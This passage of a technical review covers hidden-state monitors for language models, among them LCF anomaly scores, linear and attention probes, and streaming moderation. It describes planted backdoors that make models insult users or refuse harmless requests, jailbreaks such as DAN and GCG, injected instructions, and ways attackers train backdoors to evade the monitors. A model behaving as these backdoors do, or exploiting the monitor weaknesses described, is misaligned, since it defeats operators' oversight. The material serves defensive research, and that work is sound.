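In the Pythia family, the loss occurred only in models with 24 layers and 16 heads. A second version of Pythia 1.4B, trained on data with duplicates removed, scored 0.100, while the six other sizes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Neither choosing another layer nor replacing the linear probe with a small neural network recovered the signal.

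The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison cannot show whether the cause is the number of layers, the number of heads or something else about these models. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size, yet only one keeps the signal, so differences in training must matter too, as Carmichael acknowledges.

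Intermediate checkpoints show that Pythia 1.4B had the signal early in training. It scored 0.314 after 1,000 steps, fell to 0.113 after 32,000, recovered to 0.214 after 64,000 and ended at 0.106 after 143,000. Pythia 1B also dropped, to 0.134 after 16,000 steps, but recovered to 0.246 by the end. Because the scores vary this much, the final value may depend partly on when training stopped. Capability doesn't reliably predict the signal's strength either, since the finished Pythia 1.4B predicts text better than the finished 1B but has a weaker signal.

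Instruction tuning did little harm in five Qwen2.5 models and Mistral 7B, where each tuned version's value was between 0.009 lower and 0.097 higher than its base version's.

A probe can also fail from too little training data. With up to 450 training tokens per coordinate of the hidden state, about 400,000 in total, the probe for Qwen2.5-0.5B scored only about 0.15. With 600 per coordinate, it scored 0.215. Repeated runs at the lower amounts agreed closely, so repeating them did not reveal the problem. The type of text mattered too. Probes trained on Wikipedia kept 45 to 75% of their signal on general web pages, but most models' probes scored near or below zero when trained directly on those web pages.

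### How many extra errors the probe finds

Carmichael let the probe and the confidence score each flag 20% of tokens, then counted the errors that only the probe flagged. This count shows an operator how many additional errors an alarm would catch, which a partial correlation does not. An "error" was any token with a loss above the median, so half of all tokens counted as errors, including words that were merely hard to predict.

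Of all GPT-2's errors, the probe caught 14.9% that confidence missed. A random alarm would have caught 13.0%, because it would flag 20% of all errors and confidence missed about two-thirds of those. The probe's advantage over chance was therefore 1.9 percentage points. When each alarm flagged 10% of tokens, the advantage was 2.7 points (10.8% against 8.1%).

Carmichael also applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to three sets of questions, using chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. At a flag rate of 20%, the share of all wrong answers caught by the probe but not by confidence was 10.9 to 13.4% in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, and 4.1% and 6.6% in the other two. These figures are the basis for the abstract's claim that the probe catches about one in eight confident errors that confidence misses. Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for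 these questions and says the figures do not show an advantage over one. If confidence had caught 35% of the wrong answers, as it did with errors in GPT-2, a random alarm with the same flag rate would have scored 13%.

The probe also did little better than guessing on confident falsehoods in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its AUROCs for the three models were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556.

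These figures don't measure how much of a safety signal would remain after the same controls. A model can write harmful instructions in which every token is easy to predict, so a reading that detects next-token errors could miss them. A reading that detects harmful requests, however, might depend much less on confidence. An operator can test this by replacing the loss with a safety label in the partial correlation and controlling for output confidence and output entropy. If the controls remove most of the correlation, an alarm based on the output probabilities would do nearly as well and would not need access to the hidden states.

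## Scoring how far a prompt departs from normal

An anomaly score needs only harmless prompts, unlike the entropy trends in the previous section, which need labelled examples. Min, Pham and Sun built such a score, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They tested it on jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injections. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in a document the model has to process.

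### Earlier anomaly detectors

LCF's closest predecessor is *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which looks for backdoor triggers in the input of text classifiers, such as a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It uses clean texts to estimate a mean and standard deviation for every coordinate of every layer's output. A new text's score is the share of coordinates that lie within three standard deviations of their means, so a trigger should lower it. Over 16 combinations of dataset and attack, the mean AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.861 for the best of three earlier methods. The system could accept a false-positive rate of about 20% because it repaired suspicious texts instead of blocking them.

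This kind of count gives a coordinate 3.1 standard deviations from its mean the same weight as one 30 away. It also doesn't account for which layers normally vary together.

Results were less consistent for generative models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice" and similar) and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob" and similar). Their detectors learned normal activations from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among harder questions. Some did well, but none worked on all models and tasks. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average AUROCs were all below 0.8 and many were close to 0.5. Detection had been easier on most tasks when each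 group had only one name, probably because the activations revealed the name.

### How LCF computes its score

The operator needs about 200 harmless prompts of the kind the model will receive, but does not need a trusted copy of the model. The model can already contain a backdoor, as long as the trigger does not appear in these prompts.

1. Run each prompt through the prefill and take the layer update $u^{l}$ at the last prompt token, for every layer.
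2. For each coordinate $k$ of each layer's update, compute the mean $\mu_k^{l}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k^{l}$ over the 200 prompts.
3. Reduce each layer to one distance, then express that distance in standard deviations from its own average over the 200 prompts:

$$s^{l} = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{u_k^{l}-\mu_k^{l}}{\sigma_k^{l}}\right)^2} \qquad\qquad z^{l} = \frac{s^{l}-\text{mean}(s^{l})}{\text{sd}(s^{l})}$$

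4. Combine the layers' values, written as one vector $z$, using a matrix $\hat\Sigma$ that describes how they vary together on harmless prompts:

$$D = \sqrt{z^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}z}$$

5. Score each of the 200 prompts with a matrix estimated from the other 199. The 90th percentile of these scores becomes the threshold, which aims at a false-positive rate of 10%.

A new prompt goes through steps 1, 3 and 4 with the stored values. If $D$ exceeds the threshold, the software returns a fixed message and the model generates nothing.

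Min and colleagues compared 16 readings on Llama 3, including norms, cosines and attention entropy, and chose layer updates, which best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. Standardizing the updates gives the most weight to coordinates that normally vary little. If two coordinates both shift by 0.5 and their usual standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, the first contributes 0.05 standard deviations and the second 5.

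For Llama 3 8B, the means and standard deviations come to 262,144 numbers, or about 1 MB. Min and colleagues report that monitoring changed throughput by less than 0.1% on the two models they timed.

For 32 layers, the covariance matrix in step 4 has 528 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 200 prompts. Inverting the matrix then magnifies the errors. LCF therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the measured matrix with a simpler one that has no correlations, in proportions chosen from the data.

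Step 5 leaves each prompt out because a prompt that helped to define normal looks too normal. But the false-positive rate still exceeded the 10% target in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200, but random variation should push the rate below the target about as often as above it. A more likely cause is that the procedure re-estimates only the matrix, while the means and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3 still include the left-out prompt. This biases the threshold downwards. An operator could avoid the problem by setting the threshold on a second set of harmless prompts.

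### What happens when layers are correlated

Suppose there are only two layers, and their values have a correlation of 0.9 on harmless prompts. When the first layer's update is farther than usual from its average, the second layer's almost always is too. For two layers with correlation $\rho$, the score in step 4 becomes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

For deviations of (2, 2), this gives √(0.8 / 0.19) = 2.05. For (2, −2), it gives √(15.2 / 0.19) = 8.94.

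| Deviations of the two layers | Score with correlation 0 | Score with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8.94 |

Each layer is equally far from its average in the first and last rows, but (2, −2) scores more than four times as high as (2, 2) because it breaks the layers' usual pattern. The method discounts deviations that follow that pattern. A value of −2 also means that a layer's update is unusually close to the average, which can help raise a prompt's score enough to flag it.

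Shrinkage weakens this effect without reversing it. If the blend lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.72, the two scores become 2.16 and 5.35.

Min and colleagues explain the step differently, saying that a signal spread over several correlated layers produces a high score even if no single layer is strongly anomalous. This is true when an attack moves the layers in a combination that harmless prompts rarely produce, because many small breaks in the pattern add up. But a deviation that follows the correlation scores lower than one confined to a single layer. With 32 layers that all have correlations of 0.9 with one another, a deviation of 2 at every layer scores 2.1, while a deviation of 2 at one layer and 0 at the rest scores 6.2.

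They also give a reason for combining layers that does not depend on correlation. Different attacks show most clearly at different layers, so an operator who reads every layer doesn't have to guess which one to check.

The discount could hide a serious anomaly. In the same 32-layer example, a deviation of 4 at every layer would score only 4.2, below every threshold in the paper's worked examples (4.7 to 7.8). Real correlations may be weaker than in this example, and an operator can check them in the calibration data. Logging the largest single-layer value along with $D$ would reveal such a case.

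### Results on backdoors

Min and colleagues planted backdoors in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. They paired seven kinds of trigger with two hidden behaviours, insulting the user and refusing a harmless request, to make 56 altered models. The triggers included a nonsense word ("BadMagic"), a short phrase ("Discussing OpenAI") and a rewrite of the whole prompt in an archaic style. Each test had about 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts.

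Attack success here is the share of triggered prompts that get past the detector. Without a defence it averaged 97 to 100%. With LCF the averages were:

| Model | Attack success, corrupted cases excluded | Attack success, all 14 cases | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

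The false-positive rates of roughly 12 to 16% mean that LCF would block about one harmless prompt in seven.

The team excluded one altered Llama and one altered Qwen2.5-14B. The attacker had trained both with several triggers, picking one at random for each example, and about 77% of triggered prompts got past LCF. These models also insulted users on clean prompts, so triggered and clean activations nearly overlapped. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring how well LCF finds hidden triggers. But someone who downloads a model can't rule out such a case beforehand, so the averages over all 14 cases better indicate what LCF would achieve. Reading the model's replies to the calibration prompts should reveal the problem, since an insult in reply to a grammar question is easy to notice.

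The combined score also did poorly on Llama 3 models with the refusal backdoor, missing 30% of prompts with a combined trigger and 12% with a single-word trigger. A simpler detector that read only the third-from-last layer missed 0.5% and 1.0% of the same prompts, so that layer contained a signal that the combined score lost. The discount for correlated deviations may be one cause. Another is that every additional layer adds its own normal variation. With 32 uncorrelated layers, a harmless prompt would typically score about 5.7. A deviation of 3 at one layer would raise that to only 6.4, which is still below the 90th percentile for harmless prompts, 6.5.

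Over all 14 cases per model, the two detectors compare as follows:

| Model | Attack success, one fixed layer | Attack success, all layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% |

Reading all layers mainly protects against choosing a bad layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed layer missed 70% of triggered prompts in one case where LCF missed none. Part of the gain comes from LCF flagging prompts more readily, since its false-positive rates were up to 5 percentage points higher. The comparison doesn't show that the covariance matrix helps, because a plain average or maximum over all layers might have done as well.

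An operator with a trusted copy of the original model has other options, such as CleanGen, which compares that copy's token probabilities with the deployed model's during generation. CleanGen cut attack success on Llama 3 to 1.3% and made only about 2% of clean replies incoherent. It did worse than LCF on Qwen2.5-7B (3.7%) and Gemma-2-9B (12.3%), and it needs twice the GPU memory.

An attacker who knows about LCF can train a backdoor to evade it. Min and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 by adding the score $D$, multiplied by a weight, to the training loss. At a weight of 1, LCF still caught every triggered prompt. At a weight of 5, 76.5% of prompts with a phrase trigger evaded detection, compared with 16.5% and 4.0% for two other triggers. The single-layer detector was much easier to evade. At a weight of 2, it missed 97% and 98.5% of prompts for two of the three triggers, while LCF missed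 15.5% and 2%.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), activation-based detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. The paper also cites earlier work in which attackers defeated such detectors by penalizing any difference between triggered and clean activations during training.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of LCF. Min and colleagues trained each altered model only once, so their results do not show how much attack success would vary between training runs. They tested no model below 7 billion parameters.

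### Results on jailbreaks and injected instructions

The team tested the same method on jailbreaks, using the four models without backdoors. DAN prompts tell the model to act as an AI that can "do anything now". GCG adds a gibberish suffix found by an optimization algorithm. The role-play prompts ask for help with a "creative exercise". As a control, the team ran 100 harmful requests in plain words. The table shows the share of prompts flagged.

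| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Plain harmful requests | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmless prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

These rates count a jailbreak as detected whether or not it would have made the model comply.

For prompt injections, the team used 100 emails and 100 programming questions. Every item came in a clean version, a version with an added text instruction (for example, to answer in cipher) and a version with added malicious code. The team calibrated on 80 clean items and tested on the other 20, rotating until they had tested all of them. LCF caught every text instruction on all four models. It also caught all the malicious code in emails, where code is out of place. In programming questions, it caught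 43% of the malicious code on Llama 3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

False-positive rates were 13 to 19%, even though the calibration texts came from the same source as the test texts. General instruction prompts did not work as a calibration set for emails or programming questions, so an operator would need a separate calibration set for each use.

Min and colleagues checked whether longer inputs score higher and found that longer insertions raised the score less than shorter ones. This rules out a simple effect of length, but it doesn't show how a harmless insertion would affect the score, because every injected version contained added text. The insertions in their examples were also conspicuous, with a bracketed label such as "ASSISTANT INSTRUCTION". Inserting a harmless bracketed note into the same emails would test whether the label alone raises the score.

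### Whether each threat has its own depth

Min and colleagues report preliminary evidence that jailbreaks show most clearly in early layers, injections in middle layers and backdoors in late layers. Their detailed results are less tidy:

| Input | Where the signal was strongest |
|---|---|
| GCG and DAN | Layers 0 to 5 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Layers 3 to 12 |
| Plain harmful requests | Layers 12 to 23 |
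| Prompt injections | Mostly middle layers, but late in several tests |
| Backdoors | Late third in 34 of 56 cases, middle third in 19, early third in 3 |

Early layers probably respond to GCG and DAN because the wording is odd. For injections, the layer with the clearest signal depends on the document as well as the threat. In Llama 3, text instructions showed most clearly at layers 9 to 13 in emails but at layers 24 to 29 in programming questions. They also peaked in late layers in programming questions on both Qwen models. For backdoors, the strongest layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 29 in Llama 3 alone.

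Other measurements place the jailbreak signal elsewhere. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares each prompt with its nearest harmless and malicious reference prompts, layer by layer. Jailbreaks lie nearer the malicious ones in shallow layers and move towards the harmless ones in deeper layers. Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, ran an informal test on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The test measured the distance between the hidden states of a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. This adjusted distance peaked at layer 66 of 80 for jailbreaks and then fell by 51%. For ordinary harmful requests, it peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell by only 6 to 13%.

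These results are compatible because each method measures a different distance. They show that the depth at which a signal appears depends on how it is measured. An operator can log which layers contributed most to an alarm, but shouldn't use their depth to decide what kind of attack it was.

### Unusual input or unsafe behaviour

For backdoors, the score probably reflects a change in the model's processing as well as odd wording. On Gemma-2-9B, single-layer AUROC averaged 0.518 in the early third of layers and 0.955 in the late third. If the score reflected only a strange word, early layers should respond to it as they do to GCG's gibberish. Running the same triggered prompts through the original model, in which the triggers have no effect, would test this directly, but Min and colleagues do not report this comparison.

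The jailbreak evidence points more towards unusual input. On Llama 3, LCF flagged 92% of DAN prompts but only 27% of plain harmful requests, so the jailbreak wording must account for much of the difference. Hoffend describes a control that would measure the wording's effect, but neither study ran it. The control is a harmless request in jailbreak-like formatting, such as a question about baking bread after a fake system instruction.

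LCF flagged 92% of the plain harmful requests on Qwen2.5-14B, a result that is harder to interpret. Min and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents harmful content more distinctly. Harmful subjects may also be rare in the calibration prompts, in which case LCF would flag harmless questions about weapons or poisons too. Either way, a flag on a plain harmful request does not show that the model behaved unsafely, because a safety-trained model will often refuse such a request.

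For one programming question, the score reflected how unusual the prompt was rather than how dangerous it was. On Llama 3, the clean version scored 4.24, below the threshold of 5.57. Adding a harmless instruction to reply in a Caesar cipher raised the score to 16.47. Adding code that would give an attacker remote control of the machine instead lowered the clean version's score to 3.65, so the prompt passed. The cipher instruction is out of place in a programming question, while the dangerous code resembles the rest of the prompt.

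The score is also nearly useless for detecting wrong answers to ordinary prompts. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC for this task was between 0.475 and 0.580 on the three models tested. Min and colleagues expected this, because nothing in the prompt shows whether the model knows the answer.

Johnston and colleagues' Alice and Bob models offer another way to separate the two explanations, because the faulty rule gives the correct answer on some questions. One of their detectors for Llama identified Bob-like prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.806 when the two rules agreed and 0.766 when they disagreed, so it did no better when the model's behaviour was wrong. On Mistral the same method did slightly better when the rules disagreed (0.964 against 0.926), but it worked well in both cases.

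Unfamiliar languages cause the same problem. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a detector based on distance from clean activations flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili inputs. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to its clean set cut that rate to 7.6%, and the detector still caught about as much misbehaviour overall. An operator who notices such a gap can therefore fix it with very little data. Even the best detectors in that study missed most cases in some datasets, including insecure code and deception in calls to software tools.

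Test design can hide false alarms. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a detector, fitted only on harmless examples, that reached an AUROC of 0.994 on a vision-language model. All the harmless test inputs came from the same dataset as the calibration examples, so the detector could succeed by recognizing the dataset. The paper finds that such detectors tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for malicious ones.

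Its remedy is to collect malicious examples too and subtract the distance to the nearest malicious group from the distance to the nearest harmless group. A harmless Swahili recipe that lies equally far from both would then score zero instead of raising an alarm. However, the operator again needs examples of attacks, and a new kind of attack could also lie equally far from both groups and score zero.

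## Training small classifiers on the hidden states

A probe is trained on labeled examples, so unlike an anomaly score, it learns which departures from the norm are important. Training it takes little computing once the hidden states are on disk, because the language model's weights stay fixed.

### How to build a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

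$$s = w\cdot x + b \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Logistic regression fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by minimizing the average loss on the training examples. The loss for one example is −ln of the probability the probe gives the correct label. For example, a score of 2 means a probability of 0.88 that the prompt is harmful. The loss is then 0.13 if the prompt is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit. Most recipes also penalize large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in a small training set.

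Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, built a probe for agent runs in steps that suit other uses as well:

1. Collect labelled examples and set aside a test set. They used about 5,700 training runs from six existing collections.
2. Pass each example once through the frozen model. At every layer, save the last token's hidden state and the average over all tokens.
3. Standardize each coordinate.
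4. Fit a logistic regression at each layer, weighting the examples so that each collection and each label counts equally.
5. Choose the layer, the token option and the size of the penalty on validation examples, which are separate from the test set.
6. Refit the chosen probe on all the training data and score the test set once.

There are many ways to combine the tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compared six for their high-stakes probes. The three that took every token into account worked best: a plain mean, a mean weighted by the probe's own scores, and an attention probe, which learns one vector $v$ to score each token and another, $q$, to decide how much that token counts:

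$$s = \sum_i a_i\,(v\cdot x_i) \qquad\qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}}$$

The probe that read only the last token did consistently worse, even though attention could have carried information from the whole text to that token. With few training examples, the plain mean worked best of the three.

### What a direction can show that a norm cannot

The hidden states (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a norm of 5. A probe with weights (1, −1) scores them −1 and 1.

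The advantage grows with the number of coordinates. Take the idealized vector from the section on normal readings, which has 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a norm of about 64 that varies by about 0.7. Suppose that harmful prompts shift the state by 3 along one direction. The norm rises by only 0.07, a tenth of its normal variation, so an alarm based on the norm has an AUROC of 0.53. A probe that measures the state along that direction has an AUROC of 0.98, because the shift there is three standard deviations. The probe needs labels to find this direction, since the shift along a randomly chosen one would typically be only about 0.05.

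Jiao and Anderson found a real case of this kind. They compared pairs of agent runs that had identical messages and an identical final action, but in the unsafe run, the description of the tool the agent called lacked some information. At each layer, they computed the difference between the average unsafe and average safe hidden states, then checked on other pairs which run lay further along that direction. At the best layer, it was the unsafe run in up to 98% of pairs in general-purpose models and 94% in guard models, which are trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The guard models' output scores did no better than chance on the same pairs. When the team made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, the hidden-state comparison also fell to near chance, so it was not simply detecting a shorter description.

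Repeating the measurement on pairs that differed in openly harmful content gave a direction nearly at right angles to the one for unsafe tool use, with a cosine near zero through most layers. This is unlikely to be noise, because directions estimated from two halves of the same set of pairs had cosines of up to 0.81 in the Qwen model and 0.87 in the Llama model. A probe trained only on harmful content could therefore miss unsafe tool use.

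### The high-stakes probes

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations. In one pair, a chemical plant dumps untreated waste near a fishing town, and a school composting project loses participants. It then wrote a message for each situation in one of four languages, varying the length and tone. A classifier that only counted words labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, because words such as "crisis" and "minor" indicated the label. The team removed the texts with the most misleading words. The probe did far better than the word-counting classifier on outside data, so it had learned more than vocabulary.

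The outside data came from six sources, including chats, tool calls, medical reports and social media posts about mental health. Mean AUROC was 0.916 for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes therefore still work at 8 billion parameters, though somewhat less well. It is unclear whether the probe on Llama-3.1-8B beats prompting the same model to classify the text, because the paper lists a mean AUROC for prompting of 0.877 in one place and 0.916 in another.

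GPT-4o labelled the training and test texts, and the team discarded those it rated as ambiguous, so real traffic would be harder to classify. Some of the probe's errors are easy to reproduce. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the team deleted the word "emergency". Talk of "responsible money laundering" could make it classify a high-stakes text as low-stakes. A request for help harassing people got a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

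Adding 32 labelled conversations from the intended use, half of them high-stakes, clearly improved the probe. An operator can label that many in an afternoon. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best prompted model.

The probe's main advantage is that it needs little computation. On Llama-3.3-70B, it takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 8-billion-parameter monitor takes about 16 billion, a million times as many. These figures exclude the work of obtaining the hidden states. That is reasonable for the arithmetic, since the model computes them anyway, but copying them out of a serving engine also takes time.

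### Filtering with a probe before a costlier check

A probe takes little compute, so it can screen every prompt and pass only some to a language model or a person for a second check. In an invented example, 100 of 10,100 prompts are harmful. The probe passes on 95% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones, so the second check covers 2,095 prompts instead of 10,100. If the second check flags 90% of the harmful prompts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the result is about 86 correct alarms and 20 false ones. The second check cannot catch the five harmful prompts that the probe did not pass on.

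McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the second model the cases with probe scores nearest the median, then averaged the two scores. The combination often matched the second model's accuracy with a half to a third of the compute, though it did not improve on the best prompted model. Even a weaker second model usually helped, because its errors differed enough from the probe's. This way of selecting cases depends on their balanced test sets, in which the median score lies near the boundary between high and low stakes. If only 1% of prompts are harmful, those near the median are plainly harmless and don't need a second check. The team does not recommend this rule for deployment.

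*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies two thresholds to a probe's score. The system allows prompts scoring below the lower threshold, flags those scoring above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars were wide.

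### Reading whole agent runs

Jiao and Anderson's method, TACIT, uses a frozen Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B to read the complete record of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results after the run has finished. A probe on the reader's hidden states then labels the run safe or unsafe. In some of the test runs the agent was a different model, such as GPT-4o, so the hidden states show how the reader represents the run, not what the agent was computing when it acted. This lets a small open model monitor a closed one, but the reader's forward pass adds a modest amount of computation. A verdict took 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 and 215 for two guard models of the same size that write their verdicts as text.

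The results are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for unsafe runs and the F1 for safe runs. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and $R$ is recall (the true-positive rate). The table gives the mean over the six collections, first with every collection represented in training and then with the tested collection left out.

| Method | Collection represented in training | Collection left out |
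|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDoG-4B, best guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Several probes averaged, Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | 63.3 |
| Several layers combined, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Several layers combined, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The linear probe's lead over the guard shrinks from 18.4 points to 1.5 on Qwen3-4B and disappears on Llama-3.1-8B. On TraceSafe, one of the six collections, the Qwen probe falls from 77.5 to 41.7, below the score of about 50 that random labels would get on a balanced set. Part of the loss may come from the threshold rather than the direction, since a probe can rank runs correctly while all its scores lie on one side of the threshold. AUROC would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, performance on a new kind of agent is likely to be closer to the right-hand column, at least until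 some labelled runs from that agent are available.

### Checking a reply token by token

When a reply is streamed, a classifier that checks only the finished text gives its result after the user has read it. In *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, Li and Xue (2026) attached a small nonlinear probe to layer 21 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning. The probe scores each token as vLLM generates it, and the software stops the reply when the scores meet a trigger rule. The rule can be a single high score, several high scores in a row, or a high running total.

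On the team's Chinese test set, the probe stopped about 92% of unsafe replies within the first fifth of their tokens. It did worst on disguised text, such as text with Chinese words replaced by others that sound alike. Scoring every second token changed F1 by at most one point, but scoring every hundredth token reduced recall to between 0.19 and 0.27 because short unsafe passages fell between the scored tokens.

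F1 was 0.899 on this set, 0.750 on BeaverTails (English questions and answers), and 0.792 on a Chinese set of adversarial prompts. These numbers measure agreement with Qwen3Guard, the guard model that also labelled the training data. They also depend on a search through about 20,000 trigger settings for each set.

A comparison on 1,000 BeaverTails answers with human labels is more informative:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Added delay |
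|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe, default threshold | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.50 | about 0.1 ms |
| Probe, threshold tuned for this task | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.795 | about 0.1 ms |
| Guard models | – | – | about 0.85 | 40 to 600 ms |

At its default threshold, the probe missed almost two thirds of the unsafe answers. Changing only the threshold closed most of the gap, so the direction had transferred from Chinese to English better than the threshold had. The probe's weights take up 8 MB, compared with 14 to 16 GB for a guard. The delay in the table covers only the moderation step. The hook can also slow vLLM, so an operator should time the whole server with and without the probe.

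### When inputs change in length or kind

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples, almost all short. The tests included the same kind of request buried in long code files, conversations that became malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. They also included long harmless prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Apart from the second column, the table shows the share of attacks missed.

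| Method | Long attacks | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, peak over short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
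| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The mean fails on long prompts because harmless tokens outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful 200-token request has an average score of 2 and the threshold is 0. If it follows 10,000 tokens of ordinary code with an average score of −1, the prompt's mean score is (400 − 10,000) / 10,200 = −0.94, so no alarm goes off. The attention probe can in principle ignore the code, but even small weights on so many tokens add up.

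The team selected a design that takes the highest score over short windows of ten tokens, which keeps the request detectable. Like any maximum, it risks false alarms on long harmless texts. The linear probe with a moving average caught most attacks but also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. One of the other designs based on maxima flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

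Changes in the kind of input proved harder to handle than changes in its length. The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of rewritten ones. The paper says that one of its probes beat every language model tested, but in its results that probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The evidence that these remedies work in small models is incomplete. The team reran its designs on the 9-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2, using public datasets on subjects such as ethics, news and truthfulness. The ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, and versions that took a maximum had 0.969. However, the training and test texts came from the same datasets, so these results don't show how the probes perform when text length changes between training and use. The dilution in the example above results from averaging, so it will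 affect a small model's mean probe too. Only a test can show whether the peak of a small model's scores stays low on long harmless text. An operator can insert known harmful prompts at the start, middle and end of long harmless documents, then measure misses on the altered documents and false alarms on the originals.

### Which layer to read

Middle layers usually work best, but the advantage over the last layer can be small. In Qwen3-4B, Jiao and Anderson's probe reached a validation macro-F1 of 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and 79.0 at the last layer, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in their test results. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and checks on the rest.

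Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, used only the last token's hidden state at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and still reached an F1 of 83.5 on one set of harmful prompts and 82.7 on another. They report no results for other layers, so it is unknown whether another layer would work better. They also scored 99.1 on a further dataset, but they left out its adversarial half and tested only plainly worded prompts.

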